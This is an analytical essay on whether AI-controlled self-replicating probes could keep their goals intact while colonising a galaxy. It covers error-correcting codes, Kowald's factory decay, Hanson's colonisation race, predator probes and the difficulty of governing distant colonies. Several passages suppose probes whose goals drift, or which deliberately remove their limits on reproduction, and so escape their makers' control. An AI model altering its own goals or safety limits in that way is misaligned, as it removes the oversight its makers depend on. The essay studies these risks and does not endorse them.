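A probe's design file might be very large, since it would have to describe a spacecraft, a factory and an AI. Suppose the file is one exabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, and each round of copying gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong. The left-hand side of Eigen's formula is then 8,000. If intact probes reproduced ten times as fast as damaged ones, the right-hand side would be only 2.3. Selection could not preserve such a file, at least if every bit mattered.

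### Repairing the file before copying it

Fortunately for its makers, a probe doesn't have to rely on selection. It can carry several copies of the file, compare them bit by bit before it reproduces, and accept the value that most of them share. With three copies, an error gets through only if two of them are wrong in the same place. Each copy has about 8,000 wrong bits, but these are scattered among 8 × 10¹⁸, so they almost never coincide. The expected number of errors that survive the vote is

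3 × (10⁻¹⁵)² × 8 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹

The table compares this with a single copy and with five copies. A lineage of 10,000 generations could cross 50,000 light-years in hops of five light-years, and 10¹¹ replications would supply a probe for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

| Copies of the file | Expected errors per replication | Along a line of 10,000 generations | Across 10¹¹ replications |
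|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 80 million | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 |
| 5 | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | 8 × 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With three copies, any one line of descent would almost certainly stay perfect, but about two errors would occur somewhere in the galaxy. These would probably not damage the probes' goals. If the goals took up one gigabyte, a billionth of the file, the chance that either error fell there would be about one in 400 million. That estimate would be less reassuring if the AI's goals were spread through its whole network instead of occupying a separate part of the file. With five copies, errors would be unlikely to occur at all.

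The error rate in this example is an assumption, and a long flight through cosmic radiation could make it much higher. If it were a million times higher, about 24 errors would get through per replication with three copies, but with seven copies the expected total across all 10¹¹ replications would be about 0.00003. A probe could also repair its files during the flight, before many errors build up.

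Storing whole copies is a wasteful way to get this protection. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, proved in 1948, implies that a suitable code can make errors in a long message as rare as desired while adding only a small, fixed proportion of extra data. For the exabyte file, the extra data only has to identify the 8,000 wrong bits. In theory, that takes about 51 bits for each, or some 50 kilobytes in total, compared with two exabytes for two spare copies. The best practical codes come close to this theoretical minimum.

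Ellery (2024), in *Self-replicating probes are a reliable strategy for ETI*, answers Sagan by proposing error-correcting codes. Living cells repair their genes by physically rebuilding molecules, and the energy this takes limits their accuracy, whereas a computer only has to flip a bit back. Voyager and other interplanetary spacecraft already protect their transmissions with such codes, and Ellery suggests giving extra protection to the most important instructions, such as the number of offspring a probe may have. *AGI and Lock-in* likewise concludes that enough error correction could keep goals intact across a galaxy, and credits Shulman with a similar point in 2012.

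The three readers of Physics Today were therefore right that no probe could be infallible, but wrong about the consequences. The resources needed for accuracy grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero, but so slowly that a probe could achieve an error rate far lower than it would ever need.

### Reliable computing with unreliable parts

Even when a file is intact, the computer reading it can make mistakes. The simplest remedy is again to vote. The probe breaks a calculation into steps, runs each step on several pieces of hardware, and passes the most common result to the next step. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the hardware needed to keep the overall chance of failure constant grows only in proportion to log(w), where w is the number of operations. Going from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations would therefore only double the hardware needed. This works because each additional unit of hardware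 divides the error rate by roughly the same factor, so every tenfold increase in operations requires the same amount of extra hardware.

The hardware that counts the votes can fail too, and *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* is about whether faulty checking equipment can check itself. Von Neumann, after whom the probes are often named, addressed this problem in the 1950s by duplicating the vote-counters as well, so that each stage of the calculation corrects mistakes made by the counters before it. No part has to be perfect, but if the parts fail too often, each stage adds more errors than it removes, and extra hardware doesn't help.

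### When all the copies fail together

The calculations for voting assume that errors occur independently in each copy. That is reasonable for single flipped bits, but a burst of radiation might damage thousands of neighbouring bits at once. To protect against bursts, engineers interleave the data, scattering the bits of each block so that a burst damages only a few bits in any one block. They can also store the copies in different parts of the spacecraft.

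A design fault is more serious because it can affect every copy in the same way. If a flaw in the copying software changed the same bit in all five copies, they would still agree, and the vote would miss the error. If this happened once in every million replications, about 100,000 of 10¹¹ probes would be altered, however many copies each one carried. To expect fewer than one altered probe, the makers would need a fault rate below one in 10¹¹ replications, which is hard to establish by testing.

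*AGI and Lock-in* points out that large faults are usually easy to notice, since they tend to follow a visible accident or make the system break down at once. A probe that breaks down is lost, but it doesn't reproduce and pass on the fault. The dangerous faults are the subtle ones that leave a probe working.

A digital fingerprint would catch many copying errors. It is a short number, typically 256 bits long, that a computer calculates from a file, and practically any accidental change to the file produces a different number. A new probe could calculate its own fingerprint and compare it with the one that the home system and its neighbours broadcast. Delay would not matter, because the correct fingerprint never changes. The check could still fail if the same flaw affected the hardware making the comparison, so probes would be safer with checkers of several different designs.

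A settled probe also has to maintain its files for as long as it lasts. If 100 billion sites each repaired their files once a year for ten billion years, there would be 10²¹ votes. With five copies and the original error rate, the chance of independent errors causing even one wrong bit would be less than 1 in 10,000. Shared faults would be a much bigger risk over such a period, although the sites would also have a long time to find and correct them.

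### Kowald's failing factories

Error-correcting codes protect data, but a probe also has to make physical parts, and these can be defective even if the design is perfect. Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, proposes that such errors, which leave the data in the probe's computers unchanged, explain why no alien probes have been found in the asteroid belt.

The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, are themselves partly made of protein, so they help make the next generation of ribosomes. In 1963, the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that mistakes might compound, with bad ribosomes making worse ones until the cell could no longer make working proteins. He called this an error catastrophe. It differs from Eigen's threshold in that the machinery gets worse while the genetic instructions stay the same.

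Kowald illustrates the idea with what he calls a toy model. If each generation works only q times as well as the one before, then after n generations a probe's level of function is

S = qⁿ

and the time it takes to build a copy, in years, is

T = 425 ÷ (S − 0.1)

He sets q at 0.95, so each copying loses 5 per cent of function. The first generation takes 500 years to reproduce. Each later one takes longer, and after 45 generations function has fallen to 10 per cent and production stops. With stars five light-years apart and probes flying at a hundredth of the speed of light, the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 for the next 100. They never get beyond 225 light-years, a distance that perfect probes would reach in 45,000 years. Each civilisation would have its own small sphere of probes, and ours might lie outside all of them.

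The model predicts a breakdown for any q below 1, however close, because no generation in it can correct its parent's faults. But biologists who modelled ribosomes in the 1970s found that errors in cells grow without limit only if accuracy is below a certain threshold. Above it, errors settle at a steady level, as they normally do in healthy cells. Suppose each generation of a factory adds new faults to 1 per cent of its parts and passes on half of the faults it inherited. The fault rate then climbs towards 2 per cent and levels off. If the factory passed on every inherited fault, the rate would keep rising.

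A probe can avoid passing on faults by measuring each part against the design file and rejecting bad ones. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* lists measurement, feedback control and quality testing as the remedies for physical errors. The probe can keep its measuring instruments accurate by recalibrating them against the wavelength of light that a particular kind of atom emits, which is the same at every star. Making a precise tool does not always require a more precise one. Machinists have long made flat plates by rubbing three rough ones together in different pairs until all three match, which happens only when all are flat.

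Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe that copied itself indefinitely, but he thinks they would have no reason to. High accuracy takes time and extra equipment, and he estimates that intelligent beings would live for a few millennia at most, so they would want quick results from nearby stars and care little about a probe's fortieth generation. The fastest probe would therefore copy itself slightly too inaccurately for its line to last.

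This argument is reasonable for mortal engineers with limited resources, but much weaker for an AI that doesn't expect to die and wants to use the whole galaxy. Such an AI would have good reason to accept slower copying in return for probes that last. Kowald's argument also depends on every civilisation making the same choice, since a single one that built better probes would fill the galaxy.

Bad parts are more likely to stop a probe than to change its goals. A manufacturing fault could alter the goals only if the factory produced a computer that misread the goal file but could still run a mine, build a spacecraft and steer it to another star. A new computer could guard against this by working through many test problems with known answers before it took charge of anything.

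Some doubts about manufacturing are more basic than Kowald's. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) argues that the real limits are ageing materials and the difficulty of making every part of an industrial economy from local rock. The metallurgist asks whether any material could survive a journey of more than 10,000 years. The probe Tipler described in Physics Today would take 50,000 years to cover five light-years at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. A follow-up, Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), adds that every method of making metal the author can think of needs a furnace, and every furnace needs a heat-resistant lining that the probe must make first. If these problems could not be solved, self-replicating probes would not spread at all, and an AI would have to supply each colony with some parts from home.

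### How many generations would it take?

An AI can also reduce copying errors by using fewer generations of probes. The line of 10,000 generations above assumes that each probe flies only to the next star. Ellery's figure of 23 generations for the entire galaxy accounts only for how fast the number of probes could grow. It is about right for that purpose if each probe has three offspring, since 3²³ is roughly 94 billion. But to cross the galaxy in 23 hops, a line of probes would have to travel more than 4,000 light-years per hop and pass by most of the stars on the way.

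Armstrong and Sandberg developed a plan with still fewer generations in *Eternity in six hours* (2013). *Dyson Spheres, Von Neumann Probes, and Fermi Paradox* (2012) describes Armstrong's earlier account of the idea. A civilisation would surround its star with solar collectors and use the energy to launch trillions of probes directly at every galaxy in the observable universe. The project might take 10,000 years or much less. If the first probe to arrive in each galaxy built a similar launcher and used it to send probes to every star there, each star would be only two interstellar generations from home.

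The next table gives the most function a probe could lose each time it is copied and still stay above the 10 per cent limit in Kowald's model.

| Plan | Generations in the longest line | Largest tolerable loss per copying |
|---|---|---|
| Hops of 5 light-years across 50,000 light-years | 10,000 | 0.023 per cent |
| Long hops, with Ellery's number of generations | 23 | 9.5 per cent |
| Direct launch to a galaxy, then to each of its stars | 2 | 68 per cent |

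Even Kowald's probes, which lose 5 per cent of their function with each generation, would retain 31 per cent after 23 generations. His limit of 225 light-years therefore depends as much on the short distance each generation travels as on copying errors.

Direct launch still involves repeated copying. To make a trillion probes, the home system would probably need factories that built more factories, and getting from one to a trillion takes about 40 doublings. But every copy would be within light-minutes or light-hours of the original, so inspectors could compare each probe with the master file before launch and scrap any that failed.

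In a distant galaxy, the same plan relies on a single launch site. A fault in the launcher could affect every later probe in that galaxy, whereas a fault in one probe that hops between stars affects only its own descendants. The AI would have to make sure that the site was sound, perhaps by sending several probes and having them agree on the file before they built anything. That seems easier than monitoring 10,000 generations of probes.

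### Changes made on purpose

Voting and error-correcting codes protect a file only against accidents. An intruder who could change one copy might be able to change all of them, and so might the probe itself if learning changed its goals. The copies would then agree, so voting would find no error, and the error-correcting code would preserve the altered version. The probe could detect the change by checking the file against a fingerprint from home, but only if it were still willing to do so.

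Tipler's plan to send new designs by radio would keep old probes useful, but it also adds the risk of forged updates, which the probes would need a way to recognise. Refusing all updates would be safer, but the makers could then never correct a mistake in the original design.

Ellery concludes that Sagan's argument is unsound because error-correcting codes are so powerful. That seems right for random mutation. But the danger Sagan and Newman described, probes spreading beyond anyone's control, doesn't depend on how the probes changed. If one probe deliberately removed the limit on its number of offspring, its descendants would inherit the change without errors.

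## If probes do vary, what would selection favour?

Natural selection needs individuals that differ, offspring that inherit those differences, and differences that affect how many offspring they have. A self-replicating probe meets the second condition by design, because it passes its files to its copies. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how von Neumann's self-copying machine could meet the other two. The machine has parts that build, copy and control, and it carries a description of them all. If it also has a part that it doesn't need for reproduction, a random change to the description of that part will appear in all its descendants. If the change helps them reproduce, they will become more common.

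Error-correcting codes could make such random changes extremely rare, but probes can also differ for other reasons. Two rival AIs might each launch their own, or a colony might redesign its probes. Error correction makes selection between rival designs more reliable, because probes pass on their designs intact. But according to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), which reports experiments with small models, a lineage that copies itself perfectly no longer evolves. Selection among perfect copiers could favour the fastest design already launched, but it could not produce a faster one.

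Selection also favours whatever reproduces best, whether or not it does what its makers wanted. The experiments in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) began with random programs that could overwrite one another. Programs that could copy themselves always replaced those that couldn't, however good the latter were at the mathematical tasks the researchers had set. Among the self-copying programs, the better problem-solvers spread, but the researchers had arranged for them to interact more often. Likewise, selection would preserve a probe's usefulness to its makers only if that usefulness helped it reproduce or somebody kept rewarding it.

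The same problem affects safety limits. Ellery suggests capping the number of generations a line of probes may have, much as human cells can divide only a limited number of times. A cap would leave mutations less time to build up, but any probe that lost the cap would have more descendants than the rest.

### Hanson's race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out how selection would shape colonists over a very long race. Bostrom had this model in mind when he gave an example of a world without a singleton. The colonists send probes, which Hanson calls seeds, to "oases" such as stars. A seed that reaches an empty oasis builds a colony there, and the colony later launches its own seeds.

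Hanson assumes that nobody can own an oasis before reaching it, so the first to arrive gets it. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone. In his model, colonists have or develop different goals, and colonies are independent enough to pursue them. The race has also lasted long enough for the fastest strategies to take over at the front.

The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found at the frontier, where every oasis is still empty, is

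G = R ÷ (C × A)

Here R is the resources a colony has available, C is the resources needed to make one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. R rises the longer the colony waits, and A rises with the distance. If G were above 1 at the frontier, the leading colonists would be multiplying, and some could give up a few offspring in order to leave earlier or fly farther. Their descendants would become the new leaders. This continues until G falls to 1 and colonies have no offspring to spare. A frontier colony may launch a thousand seeds or a trillion, but on average only one survives to found another colony.

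An invented example shows how this determines the length of a stay. Suppose seeds travel at half the speed of light, and half of those still working fail in every 10 light-years of flight. A colony can launch 10 seeds after a century, 1,000 after two centuries and 2,000 after three. Each row of the table gives the distance at which one seed should still be working.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance covered | Years in flight | Speed of advance |
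|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 33 light-years | 66 | 20 per cent of light speed |
| 200 | 1,000 | 100 light-years | 199 | 25 per cent |
| 300 | 2,000 | 110 light-years | 219 | 21 per cent |

Selection favours colonists who stay for two centuries before leaving. They leave after the period of fastest growth. This agrees with Hanson's result that, at least if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, frontier colonists don't launch until local growth has begun to slow. The seeds fly much faster than the frontier advances because colonists spend half the time building.

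The example also shows why the race uses up resources. Colonists who kept a tenth of their wealth at every stop for some other purpose, such as art or science, would launch 900 seeds instead of 1,000 and advance only about 0.8 per cent more slowly. Over 100,000 light-years, however, they would fall about 770 light-years behind, into a region where others had already taken the best stars. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists would strip whatever supports rapid growth and ignore projects that are slow to yield a return, such as collecting most of a star's light.

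How many seeds the winners launch depends on how sturdy they can make each one. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) compares self-replicating probes with species that rely on numerous offspring and fast reproduction, and predicts small, light probes because they need less fuel. In Hanson's model, though, sturdier seeds greatly reduce the number needed. If seeds failed half as often per light-year, the colony in the example could cover the same 100 light-years with 32 seeds instead of 1,000, so it could put about 30 times as many resources into each. By the same reasoning, a trillion ordinary seeds would reach no farther than a million that fail half as often per light-year.

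Colonists who fall behind face a different problem, because more and more of their seeds reach targets that are already occupied. Later generations stay longer at each oasis, settle for poorer ones and put more effort into finding out which are still free. If they can't make their seeds any sturdier, they send more of them at lower speeds. Hanson (2008) suggests in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that crowding might also favour cooperation. A group of related colonists could avoid sending two seeds to the same star and keep outsiders away from the path behind them. Selection would then favour colonies that shared goals with their neighbours, though only within each group.

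The later essay also says that an evolutionary analysis needs enough variety among colonists, enough stability from parent to offspring, and enough generations. An AI that sent identical probes directly to every star would provide almost no variety and only a generation or two. Selection would also have trouble getting started while the home system was still growing quickly, because richer and more advanced expeditions could overtake any early deviants. Hanson gave the whole set of assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. The model is best read as describing what happens if nobody prevents the race.

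### Shulman's reply: race first, spend later

If the model is right, an AI that wants anything from the stars besides more colonies seems bound to lose to one that wants only colonies. Shulman replied in 2012 that the first AI could colonise as fast as its rival and pursue its other goals afterwards. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, knows of no earlier argument of this kind.

Shulman compared a civilisation that wants to fill its star systems with happy lives with one that only wants to spread. Both need probes carrying an AI, star maps and technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. An instruction to do something worthwhile once the race is over might increase that data by a billionth. The engines, shielding and factory equipment might weigh orders of magnitude more than the memory, so the extra data might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years,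 the first civilisation would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the second. Chance factors, such as meteorite collisions or the uneven spacing of stars, would matter far more.

A speed advantage of a trillionth would be too small to matter, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light-years are within reach. If two groups of probes started 10 light-years apart, the faster one would have to travel 10 trillion light-years to gain 10 light-years on the other. It could eventually surround the slower group only if the race were endless.

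A recent model of probes spreading between galaxies supports this point, although it says nothing about selection because all its probes have the same speed. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how far a wave of probes gets as

distance = u × ∫ dt ÷ a(t)

where u is the speed of the wave relative to nearby galaxies and a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t, with today's scale set to 1. The distance is marked on a map that stretches with the universe. If the expansion keeps accelerating, as it appears to be doing, the integral never exceeds a certain value. A wave that is a trillionth slower therefore gets a trillionth less far, no matter how long it continues.

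Larger handicaps would still be decisive. A penalty of one part in a billion would put a civilisation 10 light-years behind over a journey of 10 billion light-years, which is the whole starting gap. The colonists who kept back a tenth of their wealth would fall that far behind within about 1,300 light-years. Shulman's argument works only if the patient civilisation spends practically nothing on its real goals until the race is nearly over.

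Hanson agreed in a comment that a civilisation could do this, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. It would have to wait to use an oasis for its own purposes until that oasis had fallen too far behind the frontier to make a difference. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That seems fair, but the self-control then depends entirely on the program. In the experiments of *Self-Replicating Language Models*, content that affected copying adapted, while content that made no difference to it drifted. A dormant instruction makes no difference to copying, so a probe that lost it would fly just as well, and selection would not preserve it. Shulman relied on error correction to preserve it, and that correction would have to keep working for billions of years.

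Another commenter objected that captured star systems might be hard to defend, so their owners might have to put all their resources into weapons and never create the happy lives. Shulman thought the great distances between stars would make defence easier. He accepted that the need for defence could spoil very slow plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. But he thought the owners could at least use up their resources quickly, before anyone took them.

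The patient civilisation would still waste a good deal, because it would also have to use any wasteful method that made expansion noticeably faster. Less waste would be worthwhile towards the end, when few empty galaxies remained, and it would have no reason to burn up the last ones it reached.

Selection for speed acts on what probes do, and probes with quite different goals may do exactly the same things for billions of years. A race would therefore make a loss of shared goals hard to notice, though it would not by itself cause one. An AI watching its probes fly could not tell which of them still meant to stop.

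### Probes that eat other probes

Speed is only one way to get ahead. A finished probe is a convenient supply of refined metal and working parts, so a mutant that took other probes apart might reproduce more cheaply than one that mined asteroids. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested whether such predators would reduce the number of probes enough to explain why nobody has seen any. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. For R thousand prey and P thousand predators at one star, they are

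rate of change of R = bR(1 − R ÷ K) − dRP

rate of change of P = eRP − mP

Prey multiply at rate b until they approach K, the largest number the star can support. Predators destroy them at a rate that depends on d and on how often the two meet. Each meeting also helps the predators multiply, at rate e, and predators fail at rate m. Forgan then added terms for probes travelling to and from neighbouring stars.

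He simulated a network of 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre of the Milky Way. The first run started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at a single star. With time in millions of years, he set b at 0.6, K at 20, d at 1.33, and e and m at 1. The populations rose and fell about every 9 million years before settling. Setting both rates of change to zero, and ignoring travel between stars, gives about 1,000 prey and 430 predators at each star. Predators therefore keep the prey at a twentieth of what the star could support, but can't wipe them out, because predators starve when prey become scarce.

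Forgan then varied the conditions. When hardly any probes left their home star, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the totals were much the same. When prey multiplied faster at some stars than at others, the swings never died out. When some stars could support more prey than others, the swings became irregular. Large numbers of prey survived in every case, so Forgan rejected predators as an explanation for the missing probes. His model leaves out several things that might matter, including stars running short of raw material and predators eating each other.

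Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result for the prey. Foxes can't live on grass, but a predator descended from a mining probe could probably still mine. Their model therefore lets predators multiply on raw material as well as prey, while a small share of the original probes keeps mutating into predators. As long as predators can build themselves from rock faster than they fail, they keep multiplying even when prey are scarce. Eventually they destroy the original probes faster than those can reproduce, and the originals die out. The originals also die out if the mutation occurs only once.

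Both results fill the galaxy with probes, so the difference between them doesn't matter to someone asking why we see none. It would matter a great deal to an AI that had put its goals into the original probes. Under Forgan's assumptions, its probes survive alongside the mutants, but under those of Chen and colleagues, the mutants take over the galaxy. Chen and colleagues' assumptions seem more realistic about what a mutant could consume.

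Chen and colleagues also advise designers against a safety device that disables any probe that no longer recognises the others as its own kind. They fear that tying recognition to feeding could produce a predator that ate only the original probes. The number of probes would then rise and fall or level off, instead of growing exponentially. But this advice suits only makers who want as many probes as possible, whatever those probes have become. In the same model, the original probes survive a predator only if it can eat nothing else.

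Neither model gives the prey any means of escape or defence. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that a predator has to catch its prey. The original probes move outwards from home at full speed, and predators that appear later must also stop at stars to reproduce. A predator that stopped less often might overtake the prey in one direction, but not in all directions at once. The original probes would therefore remain at the frontier as long as there was empty space ahead, and the predators would spread through the region behind it.

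Even there, predators might have little success. Hanson assumes that travel between stars takes so many resources that an attack on even a moderately developed colony would use up more than it captured. If so, predators could survive only by attacking new or neglected colonies. In Forgan's equations, by contrast, a predator destroys prey just as easily at an old colony as at a new one.

### Would settled regions keep evolving?

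Nearly all settled space would eventually lie far behind the frontier. In 1998, Hanson expected these regions to hold little except abandoned colonies and a few stragglers hurrying to catch up. By 2008, he thought they would probably be full. A frontier colony could leave a few colonists behind while losing very little speed, and if attackers couldn't profitably dislodge them, they could hold the star indefinitely and send seeds to any empty neighbouring stars.

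Who lived in such a region would depend on which of the first colonists had happened to leave somebody behind. Selection at the frontier slightly disfavours leaving anyone behind and has almost no influence on what those left behind do, so Hanson expects their behaviour to be somewhat arbitrary. The race would determine which lineages owned the interior, but the owners might use it for almost anything, including pursuing the original goals of the AI that launched them.

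Evolution between settled stars would then slow down, because colonies that rarely die leave no room for others to replace them. It could continue within each star system, where travel takes few resources and different programs might compete for the same energy. Hanson mentions that local selection might eventually favour some kinds of settler over others, but doesn't try to model it.

Assadi examines when competition leads to an "evolutionary future", meaning one that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a past example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Nobody could have chosen a different outcome without global coordination.

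Three things might prevent such a future: a world government, strong agreements between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a group can safely ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders had the third kind of protection for as long as farmers lacked the ships to reach them. If competition is bound to win where all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

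P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier protections are missing. Someone who put each at one half would have to accept a chance of at least 12.5 per cent, provided that humanity neither died out nor lost control to AI first. Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers, and the point is mainly that a person must be very sure of at least one protection to dismiss the danger.

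The present may be a poor guide to the strength of these pressures, because technology now changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. If technology eventually stopped improving, as Hanson's model assumes, the same practices could stay advantageous for millions of years, and selection would have far longer to act against groups that avoided them.

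In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put separate groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. No outside competitor could then threaten a group, but rivals inside it could keep competing unless someone there was able to stop them.

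## Could a single authority survive expansion to the stars?

Stopping a race between colonies would require authority over all of them. One forum user argued that humanity should have a world government before it settles Mars, because otherwise "speed of light limitations will forever fragment us into competing factions". Finnveden and colleagues, by contrast, think that settlements too far apart to communicate could all keep the same values. These views don't necessarily conflict, because the first is mostly about control and the second is about goals.

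### Orders and punishments that arrive late

Suppose that a colony D light-years from home begins to build weapons. Home learns of it D years later, and a fleet flying at a fraction v of the speed of light then needs D/v years to get there. The colony therefore has

D × (1 + 1/v) years

to prepare. For a colony at Proxima Centauri and a fleet flying at a tenth of light speed, that is 47 years. For a colony 1,000 light-years away, it is 11,000 years. Even if the fleet flew at almost the speed of light, the colony at Proxima would have about eight and a half years. If its industry doubled every year, it would be some 350 times larger by the time the fleet arrived.

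Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* compares relying on a distant government to calling the police about a robbery and waiting three weeks for them to come. A government that slow would be little better than none. The home government could station a governor and a garrison at the colony in advance, but they would be there permanently. A reader of Hanson's blog asked why such people should keep obeying a distant authority when replacements would take generations to reach them.

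Hanson's essay, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, explains why a central government would want so strongly to control its colonies. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, which would limit economic competition, population growth and changes in values. An independent colony could drop these limits and then outcompete the industries at home. Its independence would also lower the status of the central government's leaders. But the centre could hardly approve every distant decision, and colonists could not take part in government as equals without slowing it down enormously. If a parliament had members 100 light-years away, one exchange of views with them would take 200 years.

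Two other critics of space settlement fear war more than disobedience. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022) summarises the political scientist Daniel Deudney's case in *Dark Skies*. Deudney expects colonies to fight each other and Earth over resources, and fears that someone will divert asteroids to use as weapons. He also warns of totalitarian government on Earth and in space, and concludes that humanity should not settle other worlds even when it can. The philosopher Émile Torres argues that settlers will evolve into many species with different cultures and politics, and that these species will live in permanent fear of one another and often go to war.

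Deudney's argument depends much less on distance than Torres's does. It is largely about the Solar System, where messages take minutes or hours, and it rests on his doubt that humans will build good enough institutions. Crawford answers that people need such institutions to survive on Earth anyway. He proposes a federation in which the highest level handles only what lower levels can't. This would suit a government with slow communications, because few decisions would have to wait for the centre. But a federation spanning several stars would still be slow to deal with a member that broke the rules.

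The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He considers delays within the Solar System trivial, and delays of years or decades comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He thinks only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects that Torres predicts. The comparison is generous, since messages in those empires usually took weeks or months. It also depends on life at the colony moving at a human pace. If fast AIs ran the colony, a great deal could change there in eight and a half years.

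### Agreement without a ruler

*AGI and Lock-in* considers two ways for a civilisation with fixed values to live in space. If it only wanted to outlive the Earth, it could stay in a few neighbouring solar systems, with communication delays of a few years. It could also spread across the galaxy and beyond, where distant settlements would have no practical contact. Finnveden and colleagues think such settlements could still agree over the long term, because if every expedition has stable values, each settlement can stay true to the original civilisation's values by itself. Two settlements that met much later might have developed different methods of pursuing their goals, but they could resolve the difference with a procedure that both had carried since launch.

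This claim is about unity of goals. Suppose a colony 1,000 light-years away has to choose between building habitats and building telescopes. If it shares home's goals and knows the local facts, it will probably choose what home would have chosen, without needing an order. But if its goals have changed, home may be unable to do anything about it. So settlers could be impossible to govern, as the forum user claims, even if they all agreed for a million years.

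Finnveden and colleagues seem to accept this. In one of their examples of lock-in, independent groups send waves of settlers in different directions, making global coordination permanently impossible. Their argument for lasting agreement assumes that the expeditions already share stable values, and how to give them such values is a separate problem.

Another participant in the forum discussion replied that a superintelligent AI could still govern the fragments even if humanity left Earth before building it. This is plausible for settlements on Mars. But if the settlers had already reached other stars, the AI would face the same delays as any other ruler, and the settlers might have built AIs of their own.

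### Is it cheaper to hold a star system than to take it?

A late response may still work if it is strong enough. Whether home could subdue a rebellious colony depends partly on whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that a star system is much easier to hold than to conquer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* points out that if space is defence-dominant, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. Most stars would stay with whoever was strongest when settlement began if they were given to the first to reach them, or with whoever was richest if they were auctioned.

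Nobody has experience of such wars, and Ćirković says that there have been no serious strategic studies of them. The arguments come from physics. In a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Millidge assumes that each side controls its whole galaxy and has the best technology that known physics allows.

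The attacker has three kinds of weapon:

- Lasers powered by the stars of a whole galaxy might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target the size of a planet. That could blow the Earth apart in about two milliseconds (the video says microseconds, but the energies it gives don't support that). The target gets no warning, because nothing arrives before the beam. But the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that changes course at random.
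- Missiles flying close to the speed of light can steer towards moving targets. They arrive later than the light from their launch, however, so the defender may see them coming. The defender doesn't have to destroy a missile. A laser can blind it and push it slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it did.
- Invasion ships have to slow down at their destination, which makes them visible for thousands of years. They then face an enemy with all its industry close by.

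Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would have a strong advantage. To prepare, the defender has to spread out among billions of moving habitats and build networks of sensors and lasers. A civilisation clustered around its stars and planets could suffer enormous damage.

Most of the defender's advantages also grow with distance, so they are smaller between neighbouring stars than between galaxies. The table applies the same reasoning to shorter distances, for a target that changes its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker's last view of it. The calculation leaves out gravity.

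| Distance between the two sides | Age of the aiming information when a laser beam arrives | How far the target has moved from its expected position | Warning of a missile at 90 per cent of light speed, if seen at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.24 light-years (Proxima Centauri) | 8.5 years | 270,000 km | Just under 6 months |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 63 million km | 111 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 280,000 years |

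A colony at Proxima could still dodge a narrow beam, but it would need to move more often. It would also have only months to stop a missile, instead of hundreds of thousands of years. The case for defence is therefore weakest between neighbouring stars, which is where an expanding AI would first have to keep order. A new colony would also have few habitats and sensors, and the AI at home would know exactly where it had sent the settlers.

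Ćirković is confident that defence would win between stars too. Defenders would have better information and shorter supply lines, and could destroy whatever the attacker had come to take. An attacker who wanted resources could find billions of undefended stars instead. He makes an exception for opponents with very unequal technology, but thinks such a gap hardly possible between two groups descended from humans. These are good reasons not to expect wars of plunder. They apply less well to a ruler punishing a rebel, because the ruler wants obedience, which empty stars don't provide. A colony in its first decades might also be far weaker than home, even with the same technology.

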